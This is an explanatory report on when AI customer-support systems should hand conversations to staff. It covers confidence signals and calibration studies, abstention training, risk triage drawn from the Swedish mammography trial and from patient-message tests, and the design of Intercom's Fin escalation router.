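A checker reads the question, the draft and perhaps the documents, then judges whether the draft is correct. In the simplest version, the software asks the model that wrote the answer whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this score with the answer's average token probability on a set of school science questions. For Phi-2, a small model, switching to the "True" score cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.134 to between 0.064 and 0.080, depending on the prompt. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ECE fell only from 0.383 to between 0.320 and 0.339, so confidence was still off by more than 30 percentage points on average.

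A larger checker is slower and may add little. The quoting assistant in *LoMASA* uses a small model that passes uncertain decisions to one with 27 billion parameters. In a trial on 30 episodes, the larger model agreed with all 53 decisions that the small one had made alone. Over the full test, the larger model settled only 1.5% of the quoting decisions, and most of the others passed to it still went to a person, after a delay. Using the larger model for everything raised the median response time from under 3 seconds to 47.

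A checker from another company may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. If two models were each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%. Because these models' errors overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than the 1% figure suggests.

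### Missing documents and wrong documents

These signals can often detect that the answer isn't in the documents, but it also helps to identify what is missing. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether online posts broke a platform's rules. They could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive" for lack of evidence, or "inconclusive" because the rules didn't cover the case. The design sends posts with too little evidence to senior reviewers and uses gaps in the rules to prompt policy updates. A support system could make a similar distinction. The AI should ask for an order number if the customer left it out. If no article covers cracked lids, it should hand the question to staff, and someone should write the missing article.

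Confidence scores measure how well a reply fits the text the AI was given, so they can't detect that the text is wrong or out of date. This is why the AI's confidence stayed the same when the shop changed its returns policy without updating the help articles. If an article still lists a 30-day return period after the shop has cut it to 14, the search scores the article as an excellent match. The model copies "30" with high probability and reports high confidence. Ten drafts all give the same answer, and a checker that reads the same article confirms it.

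The signals may react if the AI can also see something that contradicts the article, such as an updated rule in the order system. Otherwise the shop needs a safeguard outside the model. It could give every article an owner and an expiry date, and send all returns questions to staff from the day the policy changes until someone confirms the new text. That would cause some needless handoffs for a few hours or days, but it doesn't depend on the AI detecting the outdated article.

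### How models act on their own uncertainty

Some organizations let the model decide when to hand off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, which measured the thresholds of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, covered eight models from four families. The models made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The researchers checked these predictions against records of real human behavior. A fifth set of tasks, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as a side check. None of the tasks involved customer support.

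In most runs, the prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The table gives each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. It also shows how many times as bad as a handoff an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied error cost, in handoffs |
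|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but the reverse is true for GPT-5. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy, which no ratio of costs can justify. The accuracy sentence may have had little effect on those two models. If so, the other figures may also reflect both how a model treats costs and how it treats that sentence.

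To estimate each model's view of its own accuracy, the researchers left out the sentence stating that accuracy. If a model then escalated 30% of loan cases, and it had also escalated 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they would infer a self-estimate of 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

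A model's average estimate of its own accuracy can be close to correct even when its estimates on some cases are far off. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, and its actual accuracy was 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. Frequent escalation also doesn't show that a model estimates its accuracy well. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still escalated most of the time.

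Stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning had together helped GPT-5-mini, and the researchers also tested each change separately. The penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a handoff, so the right choice was to hand off when the chance of being correct was below 0.75. The table shows how often two of the models made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| Model and setting | Costs not stated | Costs stated |
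|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extended reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, extended reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only with both changes. With reasoning alone, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less and acted on too many doubtful predictions.

Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) brought Qwen3.5-9B close to a perfect score. Without the accuracy sentence it averaged 84%, but that average hides weaker results. The model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. If an error counts as much as 50 handoffs, any figure in that range leads to escalation, which is usually right. When an error counted as much as four handoffs, the true accuracy mattered more, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Customers'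 questions don't come with an accuracy figure, so the shop would have to supply one, such as the AI's measured accuracy on past returns questions.

### How often leading models guess

Newer models from several of the same companies differ widely in how often they guess. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results from AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions in fields such as business, law, health and software. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

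Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is therefore the share of wrong answers among the responses it didn't get right, not among all its responses. A model that never refuses or gives a partial answer scores 100%, however much it knows.

Combining the rate with other published scores gives approximate coverage and selective risk for three of the models. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, which implies that about 65% of its answers were correct and 17% were wrong. The table treats partial answers as refusals, and its last column uses the shop's prices of $50 for an error and $5 for a handoff.

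| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% | $9.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% | $4.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | $3.54 |

At those prices, the model that gets the fewest questions right is the cheapest, because it declines most of the questions it would get wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 would be cheaper than Gemini 4 Carbon only if an error cost less than about 1.6 times as much as a handoff. But the table shows how the models behave without an added cutoff. A model that guesses freely may still have confidence signals good enough for outside software to catch many of its guesses. The benchmark also tests what a model can recall, whereas a support system usually supplies the relevant documents, so the shop shouldn't expect these error rates on its own questions.

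Models have improved on this measure. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 in October 2026, after the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

### Training models to abstain

Models guess partly because training often rewards it. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. TruthRL, one of several methods that train a model to abstain, scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p, the chance of being right, is above 0.5. To match the shop's threshold of 0.90, a wrong answer would have to score −9.

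*Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* introduces SelectLLM, which fine-tunes a model to choose which questions to answer and to improve on those it does answer. SelectLLM was better at abstaining than standard methods and kept its accuracy high on tests of general knowledge, common sense and medical concepts.

Luo and colleagues trained models to rank their answers. Their method sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives more confident answers larger weights. A right answer adds its weight to the score, and a wrong one subtracts it. In a batch of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a mistake would be about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident one. The researchers used batches of 1,536.

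On questions that require combining several facts, the model got 66.0% right among the 10% of answers it was most confident in. The same figure was 45.5% for a model trained only for correctness and 53.5% for one whose training also rewarded calibration. The calibration-trained model had a much lower expected calibration error than the first model (0.05 against 0.24), but it was worse at identifying which of its answers were most likely to be right.

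In a test on medical exam questions, a strict accuracy target left almost all the questions unanswered. The models were right on 57% to 59% of all the questions, and the researchers wanted 75% accuracy on those answered. The ranking-trained model reached 78.9% but answered only 3% of the questions. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% and got 72.2% of those right, just missing the target. That is about 30 right out of 38 and 13 out of 18, so chance could easily explain the difference. Luo and colleagues' method also needs answers that software can mark automatically, and it doesn't yet cover conversations with several turns, which are common in customer support.

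Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether this kind of training improves the decision to abstain or just the answers. Raw error rates can't show which, because a model can look better by skipping the hard questions. They therefore compared methods at the same coverage and separated the errors a method corrects from those it withholds. The shop's AI would make 980 errors a day if it answered everything. Deferring 2,000 questions withholds 700 of those errors and corrects none, which leaves 280. The AI would have been wrong on 35% of the deferred questions, and a better confidence signal would raise that share.

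When TruthRL abstained, the original model's answer would have been wrong 84.3% of the time on average. When an outside cutoff withheld the answer, that figure was 59.5% if the cutoff used token probability and 84.6% if it used semantic entropy. With semantic entropy, the outside cutoff chose what to withhold as well as TruthRL did, but TruthRL still made fewer errors because its training had also improved its answers.

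The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and used a separate probe to decide when to abstain. The probe is a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. When answering the same share of questions, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other abstention methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterward. A company that rents a closed model usually can't use a probe because it has no access to the model's internals.

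An outside cutoff is also easier to change. If the shop's error cost doubles, an engineer can raise the cutoff that afternoon. TruthRL's coverage barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining, so the −9 penalty might not produce the 0.90 threshold that it should in theory.

### Whether a single cutoff is reliable

Bachar and colleagues argue that no single measure of uncertainty is reliable across tasks and models. They combined several in a simple statistical model that predicts whether the language model is right. Its inputs included token probabilities, stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" labels. In tests with models from four families, the combination beat each existing measure on both accuracy and cost.

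The paper's cost savings are probably too high. Its calculation adds the full cost of an error when the system misses it and also subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches it, so each caught error counts twice. At the paper's prices, this moves the ideal threshold from 0.36 to 0.68. But the methods ranked the same at different prices, so the advantage of combining signals may well be real.

Other results favor a single signal. The token probabilities in *LoMASA* were accurate to within two points without any adjustment, and Zhang and colleagues' outside cutoffs matched or beat models trained to abstain. In both studies, however, the researchers measured the signal on the same model and kind of question they used it for. The failures mostly involve applying a raw score from one setting to another, or trusting a score that hardly differs between right and wrong answers.

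The shop can therefore use a single cutoff if it fits the cutoff to its own checked questions and the AI's errors are similar across subjects. If the errors vary as much as GPT-5-mini's did between loans and Wikipedia comments, the shop needs a separate cutoff for each subject. Dong and Shinnou's procedure for choosing a cutoff can use any uncertainty score. A low error rate is still possible with a poor score, but the AI may have to answer very few questions to achieve it.

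Almost none of this evidence comes from customer support, so the shop should compare the signals on its own questions at the same coverage. If adding ten-sample agreement raised the share of deferred questions that the AI would have got wrong from 35% to 40%, errors would fall from 280 to 180 a day. That would save $5,000 a day, while the extra samples would cost $900 a day, at nine cents a question.

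## Sorting questions by risk before anyone answers

Even with a good confidence signal, the shop could send an answer that is very probably right but would do serious damage if it were wrong, as with the damaged heater. To catch the questions behind such answers, it needs triage, a separate step that sorts questions by type or risk before anyone answers them. Triage can run before the AI drafts anything because it depends on the question, not on the quality of the answer. The shopping site Taobao, for example, separates chats its AI may handle from the rest.

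### Three ways to handle a question

The cost rule so far has had two outcomes, but triage often uses three: the AI answers alone, the AI drafts a reply for a person to approve, or a person answers.

Suppose that approving a draft takes the shop's staff three minutes, or $1.50. Reviewers catch 80% of the bad drafts and replace each of those with a reply of their own, at the usual $5. Staff who answer from scratch make no mistakes. (These figures are invented too.) With p again the probability that the AI is right, the expected cost of a question is:

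- (1 − p) × error cost, if the AI answers alone
- $1.50 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × error cost), if a person approves the AI's draft
- $5, if a person answers

| Customer's message | Chance the AI is wrong | Error cost | AI alone | Draft and approval | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do you open on Sunday? | 1% | $10 | $0.10 | $1.56 | $5 |
| Which mug would go with a blue kettle? | 30% | $5 | $1.50 | $3.00 | $5 |
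| My kettle is cracked, but I missed the return deadline by a week | 10% | $60 | $6.00 | $3.10 | $5 |
| Someone is using my stolen card in your shop | 1% | $5,000 | $50.00 | $11.54 | $5 |

The AI is equally reliable on opening hours and stolen cards, but it should answer the question about opening hours on its own and leave the one about a stolen card to a person. It should also answer the question about the mug, even though it gets nearly a third of such questions wrong, because a bad suggestion does little harm. The refund exception falls in between, and it is worth paying a person to check it quickly.

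The stolen-card result depends heavily on the assumption that staff don't make mistakes. If they mishandled just 0.2% of these messages, a handoff would cost $15 on average, and a draft with approval would be cheaper. The thief can also keep spending while the message waits in a queue, so the shop could have its software hold orders on that card immediately and leave everything else to a person.

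Drafting can also help when all errors cost the same. With the shop's average error cost of $50, staff should approve drafts in the 92% and 80% confidence bands and write their own answers only in the 50% band. The daily cost falls from $24,000 to $20,540, and wrong answers that reach customers fall from 280 to 192.

These savings disappear if staff don't use the drafts. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians in earlier studies adopted only about 20% of AI-drafted replies and saved no notable time. When the shop's staff read a draft and discard it, the reply costs $6.50, compared with $5 without a draft. Drafting saves staff time only if they use more than 30% of the drafts.

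### The Swedish mammography trial

The best trial evidence on sorting by risk comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or a procedure in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read the images.

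*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and gives interim results for about 80,000 of the women. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. It flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations so that radiologists could read them promptly. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

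The score estimated how likely the woman was to have cancer, not how unsure the AI was. An obvious tumor would score 10 even if the AI had no doubt. The trial therefore tested sorting by the stakes of each case, as triage in customer support would do.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
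| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Because the second radiologist read only those examinations, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the other group's 83,231. The researchers did not measure the time saved. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same reduction, 44.2%, for the whole trial.

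The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with the AI's support and 73.8% without it. In both groups they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had aimed to do.

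The detection percentages can make the benefit look larger than the interval cancers suggest. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. The interval rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cases, so only about 11 fewer cancers appeared after screening with AI. Some of the 76 additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue.

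The trial also combined triage with a second change, which was to show radiologists risk scores and marks on the images. Triage accounts for the reduction in reading, but having one radiologist instead of two can hardly explain why they found more cancers. The scores and marks are a more likely reason. A support team that copied only the sorting could expect to save work but would have little reason to expect better answers.

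*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied AI-supported reading of mammograms in ordinary practice in Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives that study's results for 463,094 women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and doctors recalled a similar share of women in both groups.

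### Learning whether to rely on the AI or the clinician

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, goes further than the Swedish procedure by letting the AI settle some cases without a person. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues trained it on past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more reliable at each score, then sends each new case to whichever is more reliable at its score. Because cancers are rare, a cutoff based on the raw data could easily reflect chance, so the method smooths its estimates across neighboring scores.

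A single weight represents severity by setting how much a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm. This suits a program that looks for one disease, but a support team would need different weights for a stolen card and a late parcel.

The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England. When it deferred to the usual double reading, the combined system correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for double reading alone, and found about the same share of cancers. It needed 1.4 fewer human readings per case, a reduction of about two-thirds. But these results were calculated from old records, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases the AI passed on.

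On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the AI for only three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have produced a significant improvement. Choosing between a person and an AI is useful only if they make different mistakes and the score helps predict which of them is wrong.

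Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, ran a later test on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. A system that chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with people handling 38% of the decisions.

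One version of the system reached 97.5% accuracy knowing only which of 14 conditions it had to check for, with no information about the image. It was in effect a fixed list of who handles which condition, much like a support team's list of question types. This is encouraging for simple triage, but the improvement is surprisingly large given that all three options averaged about 92% accuracy. The dataset was also small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists' opinions into one. The third option also helped on two larger datasets, but the researchers simulated the effect of the AI's guidance in those tests.

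Whether the AI or a person is the better choice can also change during the week. The method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the AI more chest X-rays as the radiologist tires, while an ordinary deferral method keeps sending the radiologist almost the same share.

### Triage of patient messages

Patient messages are closer to customer support than X-rays are, and AI has had much more trouble sorting them. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard, such as a worsening mental health problem or a child's overdose. They found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%).

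The researchers' target for sorting without a clinician was to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of the harmless messages. No tool or combination of tools came close. The single tool with the best balance between the two measures reached about 59% on each.

The table compares the share of hazards caught with the share of all messages flagged. A tool that flagged messages at random would have roughly the same figure in both columns.

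| Tool or workflow | Hazards caught | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 15.3% |
| Sensitive first screen, then a clinician | 85.5% | 72.9% |
| Clinician reads any message flagged by at least two of the 13 tools | 93.9% | 87.8% |

The three language models missed most hazards despite being prompted to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. Giving them eight similar messages labeled by physicians didn't fix this, and Claude and GPT caught fewer hazards than before. In *LoMASA*, by contrast, similar past cases made the quoting assistant much better at escalating.

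The last two workflows in the table met a looser target of catching at least 80% of hazards, with clinicians handling the false alarms, but they saved little work. The more sensitive one spared clinicians only 12% of the messages and still missed five hazards per 1,000. At a shop with 10,000 questions a day, the same rate would leave staff with nearly 8,800 to read.

The physicians' initial labels agreed closely, so the messages usually contained enough for a person to recognize a hazard. However, the labels record judgments about the messages, not what happened to the patients. The tools also processed one message at a time and could not ask follow-up questions. Language models released since the test may do better.

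Tests on invented messages can greatly overstate accuracy. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT correctly judged the urgency of 140 of 150 messages to a kidney clinic (93%). Those messages were split evenly among three urgency levels, whereas hazards are rare in real mail. Real patients also write more casually. Basu and colleagues found colloquial language in 59% of the Medicaid messages but in only 20% of a set that physicians had written for comparison. A shop that tests its triage on tidy examples such as "my card was stolen" may miss a message like "weird charge from you guys??"

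### From screening to customer support

The Swedish procedure saved so much work because the AI put most of the cancers in a small group of examinations. To check whether its own triage does this, the shop can have staff label a sample of messages and count how many of the serious ones fall in the high-risk group. If that group must include three-quarters of all messages to catch most of the serious ones, as with the Medicaid patients, triage will save little work.

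The shop also has to set the cutoff using its own messages. The Swedish AI's developers had calibrated its scores so that about 10% of examinations would fall at each level, but only 7% of those in the trial scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the cases differed enough from earlier data to require new cutoffs.

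The Swedish trial supports going from two human readers to one, but a radiologist still read every image, so it didn't test letting an AI work alone. The interim figures would make that further step tempting, since examinations with scores of 1 to 7 took up about two-thirds of the remaining readings and yielded only six of the 244 cancers. The closest equivalent in support would be to require two approvals for a high-risk draft, such as a large refund, and one for the rest. The argument for letting the AI answer questions about opening hours alone is that a mistake would do little harm.

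The Swedish researchers could also find out whom the screening had missed, because they had biopsy reports and a regional cancer registry and followed the women for two years. A shop has no registry of bad answers, and checking a random sample of low-risk questions is a slow way to find rare failures. If one in 1,000 of those questions were serious, staff would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The shop could also search each month's fraud reports, safety complaints and payment disputes for customers whose earlier messages had been rated low-risk, which would be similar to counting interval cancers.

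## Signals during a conversation that call for a person

Triage can use only what the customer writes at the start. Many reasons to bring in a person appear later, and they can apply even when every answer from the AI is correct. A customer may ask for a person, become distressed, or request a refund that the AI has no permission to issue.

The cost comparison still works, but the probability that matters is now q, the chance that a conversation needs a person. The AI should hand off whenever

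q > handoff cost / cost of a missed handoff.

Each handoff costs the shop $5, so the cutoff is 10% if a missed handoff costs $50 and 0.1% if it costs $5,000, as with the damaged heater. At the 0.1% cutoff, the shop should accept up to 999 false alarms to catch one real danger.

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 400 synthetic episodes, has a similar preference in its scoring. A correct decision earns one point, a needless handoff loses one, and a missed handoff loses five. Handing off therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance that a person is needed exceeds 25%. The five-to-one ratio is assumed rather than derived from measured harm or staffing costs.

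### Six signals and how they mislead

The table gives a false alarm and a miss for each signal, with invented examples from the shop.

| Signal | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | "Which delivery agent do you use?" matches the keyword "agent" | "Is anyone actually there?" matches no keyword |
| Anger or distress | A customer swears at his kettle but only wants the returns address | A customer writes "fine" after a third useless answer |
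| Repeated failed attempts | A customer turns down four delivery slots because she works late | A customer gives up and opens a new chat, where the count starts at zero |
| An action beyond the AI's authority | A customer wants a receipt for a $300 order, and the rule looks only at the order total | A customer gets two refunds of $150 on one order, each below the $200 limit |
| Signs of fraud or danger | "Are heaters in the fire sale?" | "The plug has gone brown and smells odd" |
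| A topic the shop reserves for staff, such as legal claims | "Is this plug legal in France?" | "Who pays for the burn on my hand?" |

Limits on authority are the easiest to enforce, because ordinary code can compare an amount with a limit and block the payment whatever the model outputs. The code has to add up earlier refunds, or a customer can get around the limit by splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

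Failed attempts are also easy to count, but it is hard to decide what counts as one. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, studied 555 real conversations with an appointment and call-routing system. Every detection method they tried raised false alarms when callers said "no" to one time slot after another, although the callers were negotiating and the system was working. In the mathematical model from *Customer Service Operations* (2026), the best response to a failed attempt can also depend on whether an expert is free and whether another customer has arrived.

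Danger and vulnerability may justify a separate detector. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI the researchers built at the British bank NatWest to question customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments. A second model checks for signs of vulnerability or a wish to end the chat, and can direct the customer to a specialist phone line. More than 90% of its handoffs were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have made. But the researchers measured this with prepared trigger phrases, and a frightened customer may be less explicit.

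### Detecting anger and distress

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested a keyword filter that looks for angry words. It raised no false alarms, but it found only 1% of the frustrated conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the whole conversation, found 96%, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. Callers mostly showed frustration by repeating themselves, in messages that averaged about three words.

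Even newer models often miss frustration in short replies when they read only a transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) examines follow-up calls to eye patients by an AI voice agent. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. Five models read transcripts of 39 one-word turns in which human listeners had heard frustration, and each flagged only three or four. Patients in two calls gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but listeners heard frustration in only one.

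Audio helped some models, but only with the right prompt. Given the audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 turns when prompted to pay attention to delivery, and 4 with a general prompt. The models judged each turn alone, while the listeners could hear the surrounding conversation, so a router that reads the whole conversation should do better than these figures suggest.

Anger is also an imperfect guide to who needs help, since a polite customer with an unsolved problem may need a person more than a rude one whose refund has arrived. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) compared tone with a language model's estimate of customer satisfaction on 70,450 support conversations for the analytics firm Dimension Labs. The model's estimate correlated more strongly with customers' own ratings (0.47, against 0.36 for tone) and flagged unhappy customers with far fewer false alarms.

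Waiting until a customer is unmistakably angry is risky. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's customer service, human staff were much less able to restore service quality once frustration had built up. *Time to Transfer* (2020), an early attempt to learn from past chats when to hand off, treats a slightly early handoff as only a partial mistake.

### Intercom's router

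Intercom sells customer support software, including an AI responder called Fin. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, describes how the company rebuilt the router that decides when Fin hands off. (Intercom calls every handoff an escalation, even one before Fin has answered.)

After each customer message, the router hands the conversation to a person immediately, offers the customer that option, or lets Fin continue. It bases this decision on the conversation so far and any guidelines the business has written, such as "Escalate immediately if the user expresses anger about billing". If a guideline reserves questions about specific orders for staff, a customer who asks about order 12345 goes straight to a person. The router also records the reason for each decision and the guideline it applied.

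The first version was a general language model with a prompt. It worked well but added delay and gave engineers limited control over the cutoffs between the three actions. They next trained smaller language models on 100,000 examples that the large one had labeled, and reached 97% accuracy. A simpler classifier then reached 98% on English conversations, but it couldn't use guidelines, which by then applied to 75% of conversations.

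The final version uses ModernBERT, a network that processes text but doesn't generate it. ModernBERT turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and three small classifiers use those numbers. The first chooses the action, and the second chooses a reason from eight categories. The third averages the numbers for the tokens in each guideline and estimates the probability that the guideline applies. Engineers trained the whole model on 4 million examples.

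On Intercom's evaluation set, the new router, a small model, chose the right action 97.4% of the time. In service, the router has its own handoff rule. It handles 90% of cases (its coverage), is wrong on fewer than 2% of those (its selective risk), and passes the rest, mostly very long or complex ones, to a general language model. If the evaluation set has the same mix of cases as live service, the router was wrong on more than 8% of the cases it now passes on.

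All these figures come from the vendor, and Yarullin doesn't state who decided the right answers in the evaluation set. If a language model labeled that set, as one did for the first 100,000 training examples, then the 97.4% figure measures agreement with that model, and any mistake the two shared would count as correct. Yarullin also reports, without giving a count, that the new router often outperformed the old one, which implies some independent judgment of the answers.

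A router can also be highly accurate overall and still miss many messages that call for a person, because most messages don't. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages do. A router with 98% accuracy makes 200 mistakes a day. If they were all false alarms, staff would receive 200 needless handoffs, but every message that needed a person would reach one. If they were all misses, 40% of the messages that needed a person wouldn't reach one. A router that never handed off would still be 95% accurate. The shop should therefore ask its vendor for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately.

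Intercom also compared the old and new routers on live conversations. The new one decided half a second sooner and cut the cost per resolution by about 3%. Yarullin reports a statistically significant rise in the share of conversations that Fin resolved, but doesn't give its size. Fewer needless handoffs would raise that share, but so could failing to hand off conversations that needed a person. Confirmed resolutions also rose, which favors the first explanation.

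### Repeated offers, first messages and hard rules

Some behavior was too important to leave to the model. Even in the first version, code prevented Fin from offering to hand off to a person twice in a row, or from handing off on the customer's first message, unless a guideline allowed it.

Under Intercom's current instructions, *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin offers to transfer the customer to a person when she is upset, repeats herself across three turns, or writes "agent" or "support" without making clear what she means. If something would trigger a second offer immediately after the first, Fin hands off instead of asking again. A clear request for a person normally leads to an immediate handoff, but if the customer makes one right after Fin introduces itself, Fin responds with an offer instead.

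The limit on repeated offers prevents a loop in which Fin keeps asking the same question. The first-message limit gives Fin a chance to help customers who type "agent" out of habit. It also delays customers who already tried the chatbot yesterday evening or whose heater is smoking, so the shop would need a guideline that exempts reports of dangerous products.

Businesses using Intercom's Fin can add hard rules or guidance for handoffs. A hard rule checks data, such as whether an order total exceeds a set amount, and if the rule matches, Fin hands off without answering. Guidance is written in ordinary language, such as "escalate if the customer mentions a competitor." It can cover situations that no database field records, but the model has to interpret it, and Intercom warns that broad guidance can sharply increase handoffs.

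Some hard rules are less reliable than they seem. A business can write a hard rule for conversations with negative sentiment, but the rule depends on how accurately Fin detects that sentiment. Rules can also miss a channel. Those created before October 20, 2026 don't apply to phone calls until someone adds that channel, so an old rule about injuries could miss an injured caller.

For actions beyond Fin's authority, a business can have Fin ask a staff member for input and then finish the conversation itself. The business also chooses whether Fin waits, hands off, or sends its latest draft and carries on if nobody responds in time. Sending the draft would defeat the purpose of asking when a refund is above the limit.

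### When fixed code makes the decision

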